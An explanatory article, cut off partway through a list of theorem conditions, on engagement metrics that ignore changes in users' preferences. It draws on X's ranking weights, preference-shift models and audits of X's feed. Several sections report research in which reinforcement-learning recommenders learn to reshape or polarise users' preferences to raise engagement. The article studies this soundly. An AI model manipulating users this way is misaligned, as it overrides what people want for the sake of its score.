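# Engagement metrics that ignore preference change, and how optimising them can overwrite what users want

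## What engagement metrics are and how systems are optimised for them

An engagement metric is a score that a company computes from what people do with a system, such as what they click, how long they watch, and whether they reply or come back the next day. Companies use these scores to judge and train recommender systems, the software that picks the posts, videos or products a person sees. They judge chatbots similarly, by ratings and repeat use.

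Engagement metrics record behaviour, which depends on what a person likes at the time. What people see on a screen can change what they like, but a score built from clicks and minutes watched doesn't measure that change. If a feed turned someone who enjoyed cooking videos into someone who wanted only political quarrels, it would keep its good score as long as that person kept watching.

### The recommendation loop

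A recommender works in a loop. It uses the history of what it has shown a user and what the user picked to produce a slate, the set of items the user sees next. The user picks something from the slate, and the system adds the slate and the choice to the history. The rule for producing the next slate from the history is the policy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write the policy as π, which takes all slates s and choices x up to step t and produces the slate for step t+1.

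The model also includes the user's state, which the recommender cannot observe. The state is everything in the person that shapes later behaviour, including beliefs, mood and habits as well as preferences. It changes after each choice, in a way that depends partly on the slate. The recommender's only data are the slates and choices, so it has to infer the state and its changes from them.

### From predicted actions to one score

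To fill a slate, a platform needs a way of ranking thousands of candidate items. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published how it does this. The documentation that X (2026) released in May with the code of its "For You" feed describes a pipeline that gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere on the network that resemble what the user has engaged with before, and discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then reads the user's engagement history and estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger on it, mute its author or report it, among other actions. The ranking score is a weighted sum of those estimates:

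Final score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. According to X, its engineers have removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, so the system predicts what a user will find relevant from that user's past engagement.

X added the weights themselves in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on that release, lists them, and a selection gives the flavour:

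| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Viewing time has its own small weight, 0.004 per predicted second, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code. The post puts the number of separate predictions at about sixty.

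The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected, according to Antipov's summary of a note in the code. X's developers added the note after some commentators divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the sum.

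Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a recipe post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. If only those three actions count, the recipe scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.002, or about 0.15. The viewer is half as likely to like a post about a political quarrel (10%), four times as likely to reply to it (4%) and ten times as likely to report it (0.01%). That post scores 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.023, or about 0.23, so it ranks above the recipe.

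X adjusts the result afterwards. Further posts by the same author count for progressively less, and posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep only three quarters of their score. The product team can also change individual weights. For example, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when two people follow each other. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that when X published the code, it withheld the software that predicts whether a post breaks its rules.

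Other large feeds work the same way. According to Meta, Facebook's feed gathers the available posts and uses thousands of signals about each to predict what the user will find most interesting. Facebook (2021) explained that it ran several predictions for each post. It also surveyed users on whether a post was worth their time, so that the values in its ranking would match what people call meaningful. A platform can therefore include more than raw behaviour in the score. But survey answers reflect what users want on the day they respond, when the feed may already have influenced their preferences.

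### Short-sighted and long-horizon systems

Each probability in X's formula is for something the viewer might do with the post in front of them. The people who set the weights may be thinking about next month's traffic, but the scoring step covers only the current screen. Engineers call such a system myopic, or short-sighted, because its horizon, the number of future steps whose score it counts, is one.

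Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that software uses to choose actions, by trial and reward. The software acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher total reward. The total can cover many steps, so the policy can favour an action that earns little immediately but leads to more reward later. In a recommender, the action is choosing a slate of items to show, and the reward is engagement.

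Suppose that slate A brings in 1.0 units of engagement today but bores the user, so that each of the next four visits brings in only 0.2. Slate B brings in 0.7 today and 0.6 on each of the next four visits. A system that maximises only today's engagement picks A. A system with a horizon of five visits picks B, which totals 3.1 against A's 1.8. This may well be better for the user, since a longer horizon favours clickbait less. But a longer horizon also rewards the system for any effect today's slate has on the user that raises later engagement.

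Carroll and colleagues describe a move from short-sighted systems towards what the industry calls long-term value systems. Citing papers from 2019 to 2022, they name YouTube and Meta among the companies behind notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, and credit this work with significant gains in real-world performance. More recently, *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement-learning framework for recommenders at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. However, a system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise for the long term, because engineers can run it with a horizon of one step.

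Systems can also optimise for long-run engagement without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, notes that many existing methods favour immediate clicks and saves over retention. It reports finding no reinforcement-learning approach that targeted return visits at Pinterest's scale while also handling attribution, the problem of working out which earlier item brought a user back. Its simpler system predicts how likely a user is to save an item and later come back to it, then moves items with high predictions to the top. The system still ranks one slate at a time, but it ranks by a proxy for future visits. This makes the two types of system harder to distinguish, because a company can pursue long-run engagement through the ranking score as well as through the training method.

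Research on long-horizon optimisation has continued. The title of *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) names lifelong value as the target, which is about the longest horizon possible. It is much harder to establish how much of any big feed runs on long-horizon reinforcement learning today. X's ranking code is unusual in being public, and its scoring formula has a short horizon.

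### Choices as evidence of preferences

To study how a feed affects its users, researchers need a way to represent what a user wants. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a vector u, a list of numbers giving the weight the user currently puts on each feature of an item. The item's features form a second vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product u·x, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

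If the two features are politics and cooking, a user with u = (2, 1) cares about politics twice as much as about cooking. A debate clip with x = (0.8, 0.1) has the value 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.7, and a recipe video with x = (0.1, 0.8) has the value 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.0.

The user will not pick the debate every time. A choice model, an assumed formula that links preferences to picks, gives the probability of each pick. The model in the paper's experiments multiplies an item's value by a constant and makes the chance of picking that item proportional to the exponential of the result. The constant sets how consistently the user picks the item they value more. With the constant at 1 and each item shown once, this user picks the debate about two times in three. A researcher who sees only the picks can use the same formula to estimate u.

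Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. Ranking by engagement relies on this inference when it treats a click or a reply as a sign that the user values the item. It also relies on it when it treats that response as evidence of preferences that already existed, for the system to discover and serve.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports evidence against the first of these assumptions, from a study of 715 X users published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers asked each user to fill in a survey based on a standard psychological scale of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then used the same scale to score posts in the user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose to follow. X's algorithm was more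 likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's stated values than if they matched them.

Stanford HAI's explanation is that people engage more with content they disagree with, and that the ranking counts an angry reply as interest. This fits the published weights, which count a reply ten times as much as a like. Clicks may be a more accurate record of what people want than surveys, in which people can describe themselves as they would like to be. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, acknowledges that users seek content that matches their values but react to content that offends them. Still, a single number cannot measure what a person wants if their clicks and survey answers conflict.

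The study compares feeds with values that each user stated once, so it does not test the second assumption, that preferences stay fixed while the system serves them. Carroll and colleagues give preferences a time index, u_t, because they may change. They also concede that u is a thin notion of preference, which captures what drives behaviour at the moment but is not well suited to long-term preferences, such as a wish to spend fewer evenings on quarrels. On this point they cite *How actions create—not just reveal—preferences*, a 2008 article by the behavioural scientists Dan Ariely and Michael Norton. If actions help create preferences, a click cannot be treated as a measurement of something fixed.

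Chatbots raise the same questions because developers tune them in a similar way. Developers collect ratings of a chatbot's replies, either from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up button. They train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. They can also compare versions of the chatbot by how much people use each one and how often users return. In the terms used for recommender systems, the conversation so far is the history, the reply is the slate, and the rating is the click. A rating is more deliberate than a click, but it also records what the user approves of at that moment.

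### Where "preference-change-agnostic" comes from

The term comes from the same 2022 paper, which Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They call standard engagement metrics "preference-change-agnostic" because they "do not directly assign value to preference shifts", or to shifts in any other part of the user's state. They write that a system would count as performing well even if it completely overwrote a user's preferences, as long as the user stayed engaged.

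Carroll and colleagues do not claim that platforms have done this to anyone. They tested their ideas on simulated users and noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They accept that people's tastes often change without harm, but they object that current systems ignore changes in the user, whether harmful or not. They argue that designers should estimate the shifts a recommender would cause, and decide whether those shifts are acceptable, before releasing it.

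The word "directly" matters in their definition because a change in what a user wants can still raise or lower an engagement score indirectly. The user clicks on different things, and only the clicks enter the score.

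## Why an engagement score gives no value to changes in the user

Suppose an engagement score were a perfect measure of value, so that the number a platform recorded for an item always equalled what the item was worth to the user at that moment. Carroll and colleagues assume this in their model. It is a generous assumption, because it sets aside every click that people make in anger or by accident. With u_t for the user's preferences at step t and x_t for the item the user picks, the score over five steps is

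Score = u₀·x₀ + u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + u₃·x₃ + u₄·x₄

or Σ u_t·x_t for short. Each term multiplies an item by the preferences of the same step. No term compares the later preferences with u₀, the ones the user started with.

A designer could add a term that subtracts points in proportion to the distance between u_t and u₀, or one that adds points for changes the designer considers good. Leaving out any such term sets the direct value of a preference change to zero, the assumption Carroll and colleagues object to.

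An engagement score gives no value to changes in the user, even welcome ones. Many people would say that someone who learns to enjoy harder books has gained something beyond the pleasure of each book. The score leaves out that gain, as well as the loss when someone acquires a taste they would have been better off without.

### A five-step example

A user starts with preferences (1, 0), caring only about the first of two features. Item A = (1, 0) has only the first feature, and item B = (0, 1.5) has only the second, at a higher level. The system shows one item at each step, and the user takes it. Seeing A does not change the user's preferences. Seeing B once changes them to (0.6, 0.8), and seeing it again changes them permanently to (0, 1).

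| Step | Score if the system shows A | Preferences if the system shows B | Score if the system shows B | B's value by the starting preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | | 5.7 | 0 |

B wins by 5.7 to 5, although by the user's starting preferences all five showings of B were worthless. (The horizon matters here, since B takes the lead only after four steps.)

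If the first feature is light thrillers and the second is demanding novels, the user has become a more ambitious reader. If the second is instead gambling streams, the user has developed an expensive habit. The score is 5.7 in both cases because the arithmetic is the same. It would also be 5.7 if a different person, who had always liked B, had started using the phone at step 2.

Maximising the score can also prevent a good change. If we weaken B to (0, 1), so that the demanding novels give a little less pleasure per sitting, its total falls to 0 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.8. A system that maximises the score now shows thrillers for all five steps, even if the reader would have been grateful to be pushed towards the novels.

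A little algebra separates the two sources of the score:

Σ u_t·x_t = Σ u₀·x_t + Σ (u_t − u₀)·x_t

The first sum on the right is what the items were worth by the user's starting preferences. The second is the extra value from the change in those preferences. For A the two sums are 5 and 0, and for B they are 0 and 5.7. The engagement score adds them with equal weight, so a platform that looks only at the total cannot tell whether the value came from meeting the user's starting preferences or from changing them.

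Carroll and colleagues set up a simulation in which shifting users' preferences would increase engagement. The recommender they trained for long-run engagement averaged 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Measured by the users' initial preferences, the items chosen under the long-run recommender had a value of −0.08, compared with 1.99 under the short-sighted one.

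### Three separate faults

An engagement score can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

An engagement score can mismeasure value even for a person whose preferences never change, as when someone replies to a post because it made them furious. It also gives no direct value, good or bad, to a change in preferences. But it can value a change indirectly, through later scores. Once the user in the example has moved to (0, 1), every showing of B scores 1.5, where A scored 1, so a system that counts future steps raises its total score by causing the move. The indirect value can also be negative. A user who comes to prefer evenings offline will engage less, so a system that maximises engagement lowers its score by encouraging that change.

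The example contains no measurement error, since the score at each step equalled what the item was worth to the user at that step, but the other two faults remained. This matters for reform because most researchers working on better feeds try to bring the score closer to what users value and say little about when they value it.

### Mismeasurement when preferences stay fixed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having two selves, an impulsive one that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective one that thinks ahead. The paper introduces the model with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The platform in the model wants to make users happy, but it can fail because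 it can observe only how long they stay.

Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self. Each item also costs 1, which is what the person could have gained by doing something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and still cost 1 each.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item, whether or not the reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

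A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items out of impulse. This gives

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is below zero, the reflective self does not open the app. The table shows some cases with v = 2.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
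| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of ten items, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other nothing, and the platform cannot tell from session length alone which it has built. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only p, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit. Slightly beyond that setting, the user quits altogether. Engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

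In the model, engagement can sometimes be a good guide. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case session length and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. One can also object to treating the reflective self as the real one, since a person who laughs at silly videos for an hour isn't obviously making a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective self's view as their standard without arguing for it at length.

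In the model, v, q and p don't change as the user consumes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that formal models of addiction also include the effect of past consumption on what a person gets out of later consumption, and that their own model omits it. The user who ends up with zero benefit has the same preferences as before. The problem is therefore only mismeasurement, which a platform could correct by learning which content is moreish and which is good.

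### Estimating value from behaviour

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, offer a way to make that kind of correction. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did with the item. They maximise that probability instead of a weighted sum in which someone chooses by hand how much a reply or a click should count.

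Nobody observes V, so the method needs one action whose meaning the designer is confident about. Milli and colleagues call this action the anchor. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They also drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which actions depend on which others. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet. With the anchor, the diagram and the data, they could work out how strongly each of the other actions indicates value. Roughly, an action is better evidence of value the less it correlates with pressing the button.

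They fitted the model to three days of notifications on Twitter, in a system covering millions of users. They assumed a 50% starting chance that a user valued a notification. A click raised the estimate to 65%, watching the video to 77%, following a link to 84% and replying to 93%. The model also captured combinations of behaviour that a weighted sum would miss. A long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91%), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app when they clicked (64%).

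These figures depend heavily on the diagram. An earlier version did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. In that version, a click lowered the estimate to 32%, and most other actions lowered it too. Milli and colleagues fixed the diagram and then checked that the results were in a sensible order. They did not compare the estimates with users' own answers about what they valued, though they recommend doing so.

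Even a well-tested version would correct only mismeasurement. In the five-step example, the user might well press "See less often" on B at step 0, but would have no reason to press it at step 2. Milli and colleagues suggest refitting the model on new data from time to time to account for changes in how people use the platform. Refitting after the shift would correctly show that this user values B.

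### Engagement ranking against stated preferences

Experiments can measure the gap between engagement and value on real feeds, and several recent ones compare what engagement ranking shows people with what they say they want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered audit comparing Twitter's ranking with its reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. The researchers also tried ranking by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers, since people may say they want posts from their own side. So a ranking that follows stated preferences can still have effects that its users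 would not have chosen.

The newest comparison is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Stanford HAI's account of 715 X users. It measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The average correlation was 0.30 between users' stated values and the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their stated values and the values that X's ranking amplified from those same accounts. So users had chosen accounts that fitted their values moderately well, and the ranking introduced the mismatch. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

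In the paper, the posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the party. For replies, the suspected cause, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. This fits badly with the 2021 model of Twitter notifications, in which a reply was one of the stronger signs that a user valued a tweet. However, the two studies measured different things, and a person may value an argument with someone whose values they reject. The evidence on replies is also thin, because the engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only a small share were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested their explanation causally.

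There is some evidence that people would be happier with a feed that followed their stated values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. They asked each participant to create an ideal news feed for an imaginary person. The participants rated these feeds as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the feeds' sources had better reliability ratings. The study is small, and its design favours this result because Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, and because curating a feed for someone else is different from using it every day.

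*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that re-ranked people's own X feeds by a single basic value and tested whether they could tell the result from X's engagement ranking more often than chance. The results show that a platform could build such a feed and that users would notice the difference, though recognising a feed is a weaker test than preferring it.

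Together, these studies are decent evidence that engagement ranking mismeasures what users want, at least for political content on X. None of them recorded what the same people wanted before the feed could influence them, so they provide no evidence on whether the feed had changed anyone.

### Who gives the verdict, and when

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), from a working group at Georgetown University, gives the fullest set of proposals for replacing engagement. It recommends that platforms optimise for "long-term user value", defined as outcomes that fit a user's deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations. It sorts signals by how deliberate, effortful, explicit and clear they are, and recommends relying more on those that score high.

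The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a two-page companion to the report, ranks the evidence. The settings that users choose for themselves come first. Where there are none, a platform can look at the accounts people follow, survey users, or use some users' answers to predict what others would say. It can also ask small groups to deliberate at length about what the system should aim for. Surveys of regret then serve as an outside check.

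This is a sensible response to mismeasurement, but the definition does not specify the date at which a user's aspirations count. Each of these signals is a person's judgement at a particular time, and if the system changes that person over time, the result depends on when the judgement is made.

Long-term retention is stronger evidence than a click that people benefit from a product, but it doesn't prove that they do. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and member of the Georgetown group, argues that people who come back for months or years are probably getting something out of a product. He also says that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention. Moehring and colleagues list long-term retention among the clear signals, together with survey answers. But in the two-selves model, a user whose benefit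 is zero still comes back, so returning shows only that a visit isn't worse than the alternatives.

The difficulty is greater when preferences change, because the feed has already shaped the user who decides whether to return. In the example, retention could count against B only at step 0, where B is worth nothing to the user and they might leave. Once they have reached (0, 1), they have more reason to return than a user who gets A. Retention can therefore penalise an abrupt shift that drives people away, but it gives a gradual shift a full score.

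Suppose the platform runs a satisfaction survey at step 4, asking how worthwhile the last item was. The user who has been seeing B answers 1.5, and the one who has been seeing A answers 1. Both answers are honest and accurate, but the survey still favours B because the user who has been seeing B answers it after their preferences have changed.

Asking users for feedback more often is not enough to detect changes in what they want. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. If the feed changes what someone wants in the first month, their feedback in the third month reflects their changed preferences. The platform could detect the change by comparing early answers with later ones, but a ranking that simply follows the latest feedback makes no such comparison.

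Large platforms usually survey a small fraction of users and predict everyone else's answers. They therefore judge each person's feed partly by answers that other people gave earlier. This can slow the drift a little, because the model uses old answers until engineers retrain it. If the feed has shifted most users' preferences in the same direction by then, the new answers will reflect that shift.

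A reasonable defence of surveys is that a feed may change what people click on without changing their considered values, so a survey would measure something the feed hasn't affected. The X study offers some support for this. Its participants were active users, yet they reported values at odds with what the ranking amplified, so the feed had evidently not aligned their values with what it promoted. But their values might have been even further from the feed a few years earlier, and a single survey can't rule that out.

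**Regret surveys** at least ask people to look back. A user who opens the app on impulse every night and wishes they didn't will report regret, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute is right to treat widespread regret as a sign of bad design. But people feel regret only if they still partly hold their old standard. The user at (0, 1) has no interest left in what A offers and so has nothing to regret. A survey will therefore find less regret the more completely a system has replaced someone's preferences.

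**Settings and follows** can be old, which makes them useful in a way that satisfaction surveys are not. A user who asked two years ago for less political content made that choice before two more years of the feed could influence it. A list of followed accounts also records past decisions, and the 0.30 correlation on X suggests that it contains real information about what people value. If the user in the example had limited the feed to accounts that post A, the shift to B would never have begun.

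Settings that stay fixed when the user changes can also go stale. A reader who would have come to love demanding novels stays with thrillers because of a box they ticked earlier. If users update their settings, they do so with preferences that have already changed, so the settings no longer protect the original ones. The platform also influences which accounts users follow, since account suggestions usually come from a recommender too. And the Knight-Georgetown Institute concedes that only a minority of people change their settings at all.

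So designers favour the user's earlier preferences if they rely on an old setting, and the later ones if they rely on a new survey. They can also specify in the objective that preferences from a particular time count, but then they need a reason for choosing those preferences.

Moehring and colleagues also make recommendations about law and testing. They want platforms to publish the inputs and weights of their ranking and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Users should have a choice of recommenders, including at least one that serves long-term value, and minors should get such a recommender by default. Platforms should also run holdout experiments that exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months, with public results and an independent audit.

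The holdout experiment is the most relevant of these to preference change because it supplies a comparison that no engagement score contains. Suppose one group gets B for a year while the holdout group stays with A. If the platform asks only how satisfied people are, the B group reports 1.5 per item and the holdout group 1, so the shift looks like an improvement. If it also asks both groups what they would like to see, the difference between their answers estimates how much the new design changed people's preferences. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was good, and the two groups would probably disagree.

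## How optimising long-run engagement rewards changing the user

A system scored on future engagement can sometimes raise its score by changing what the user wants. When this is possible, the system has an influence incentive.

### How the incentive arises

For a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, the user is part of the environment, and what the system shows them now can affect how they respond later. The trained policy reflects how users respond to what they see, including how their responses change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system must implicitly model these changes to maximise its total reward. If some sets of recommendations move users towards preferences that produce more clicks, training will favour those sets.

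A recommender can learn to change users' preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose a recommender in training shows item B from the five-step example to a few thousand new users, more or less at random. Their scores over five visits average 5.7, compared with 5 for users who get A, so the next update makes the recommender more likely to show B to new users. Nothing in the code refers to preferences, and an engineer who checks the logs will see only that B starts slowly and does well later.

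The incentive also requires that some preferences yield more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some might, and build a third into their simulation.

Platforms have more content for some tastes than for others. A video site with forty good films about bell-ringing and a million about football will soon run out of things to show a bell-ringer, so it gains if the bell-ringer becomes interested in football.

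Strong tastes also produce more engagement than neutral ones. In the vector model, a user with preferences (1, 1) gets a value of 1 from an item (1, 0), while a user with preferences (3, 0) gets 3 from the same item.

Finally, predictable users are easier to serve. Suppose a slate holds two items, worth 1 and 0 to the user. If the choice model's consistency constant is 1, the user picks the better item 73% of the time, so the slate yields 0.73 on average. If the constant is 4, the user picks it 98% of the time, and the slate yields 0.98. The user values the items the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from choosing more consistently.

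The simulation in the 2022 paper used this third mechanism. Carroll and colleagues made the constant depend on a user's preferences, with peaks of 1 and 4 in two regions, and started all users outside both regions. The recommender they trained for long-run engagement moved users from their initial preferences into one region. They acknowledge that a recommender would not do this in every real setting.

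The three reasons can conflict. For example, a fanatical bell-ringer has a strong, predictable taste that the site can hardly supply. The direction in which an engagement-maximising system pushes people therefore depends on its catalogue and audience, and is not necessarily towards extremes.

### How far ahead the system has to look

Changing a user usually costs some engagement at first. In the five-step example, the user gets nothing from B on the first showing, and the system gives up the 1 it would have earned from A. These are the running totals:

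| Horizon | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.7 |

A system that counts up to three steps shows A, and one that counts four or more shows B. After n steps, the total for A is n, and the total for B is 1.5n − 1.8 from the second step on. From the fourth step on, B's lead grows by 0.5 with each step, and after 30 steps the totals are 43.2 for B and 30 for A.

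Changing the user raises total engagement only if the new preferences yield more per step than the old ones and the horizon is long enough to recover the initial loss. If B is the weaker item (0, 1), it yields 1 per step once the user has changed, which is no more than A yielded all along. B then stays 1.2 points behind however long the horizon is.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy without being told about it. They call the result user tampering and define it with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and separate symbols mark decisions, rewards and everything else.

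The paper uses two students to explain why the diagram must include the user's hidden interests. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Later clicks therefore depend on interests that the record doesn't show and that today's recommendation can change.

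In the diagram, a recommendation can lead to a reward by two kinds of route. On the intended route, the recommendation leads to a click, which leads to a reward. On the other, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which alters later clicks, and those clicks lead to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the second route exists and the recommender can raise its expected reward through it. They say a policy "exploits" tampering if it differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

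In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents each user as three probabilities of clicking on a post, one for each type of source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
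| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These numbers change only when a left-wing user sees a right-wing post or a right-wing user sees a left-wing post. The user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side is then multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The chance can't go above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to many opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

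The recommender earns one point per click. Its only inputs are counts of the posts it has shown from each source and the clicks they received, so it has no access to the users' three numbers. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. They used the basic version instead of the neural-network version common in industry because the basic one provably converges towards the best policy.

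They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, mostly got centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with types of user absent from training, such as one who started with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing posts.

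Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase total clicks. If the strong-left user sees 30 left-wing posts and nothing else, they will click on about 30 × 0.4 = 12 of them. Suppose each right-wing post raises their chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 8% (a figure chosen for illustration). After eight right-wing posts, that chance has risen from 0.4 to 0.74. Those eight posts bring in 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22, all left-wing, bring in about 16.3, for a total of about 17.

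Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the policy with a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with the one that has done best. The alternative earned about as much reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though another policy offered similar rewards. One could equally conclude that tampering gained very little here. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the alternative polarises users a little by accident.

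The simulation leaves out things that might discourage tampering. Its users never get annoyed and leave, even during a long run of posts they dislike, and nothing outside the feed affects them. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified, and call for tests with more sources, longer sessions and neural-network versions of the algorithm. Their result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a way of changing users if one exists, but not that real users can be moved so easily, because the researchers themselves wrote the rule for how simulated users change.

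### When a long horizon guarantees the incentive

A simulation covers only the users its designers wrote, so a general result would be more useful. Carroll and colleagues proved one in 2024. They say a system influences a user if the user's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They define an influence incentive as a case where every policy that maximises the score influences the user. This definition is broad because it includes changes that are only side effects of maximising the score.

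Their theorem concerns a system that adds up rewards as the user experiences them at each step, which is what reinforcement learning on engagement does. It applies under these conditions:

- The number of possible situations is finite, and each action has a single, certain result.
- The user can have only two sets of preferences. They start with the first and acquire the second only if the system takes a particular action, in a situation that it can reach.
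- The user can't go back.
- Once the user has changed, some policy earns more per step in the long run than any policy that leaves the user unchanged.

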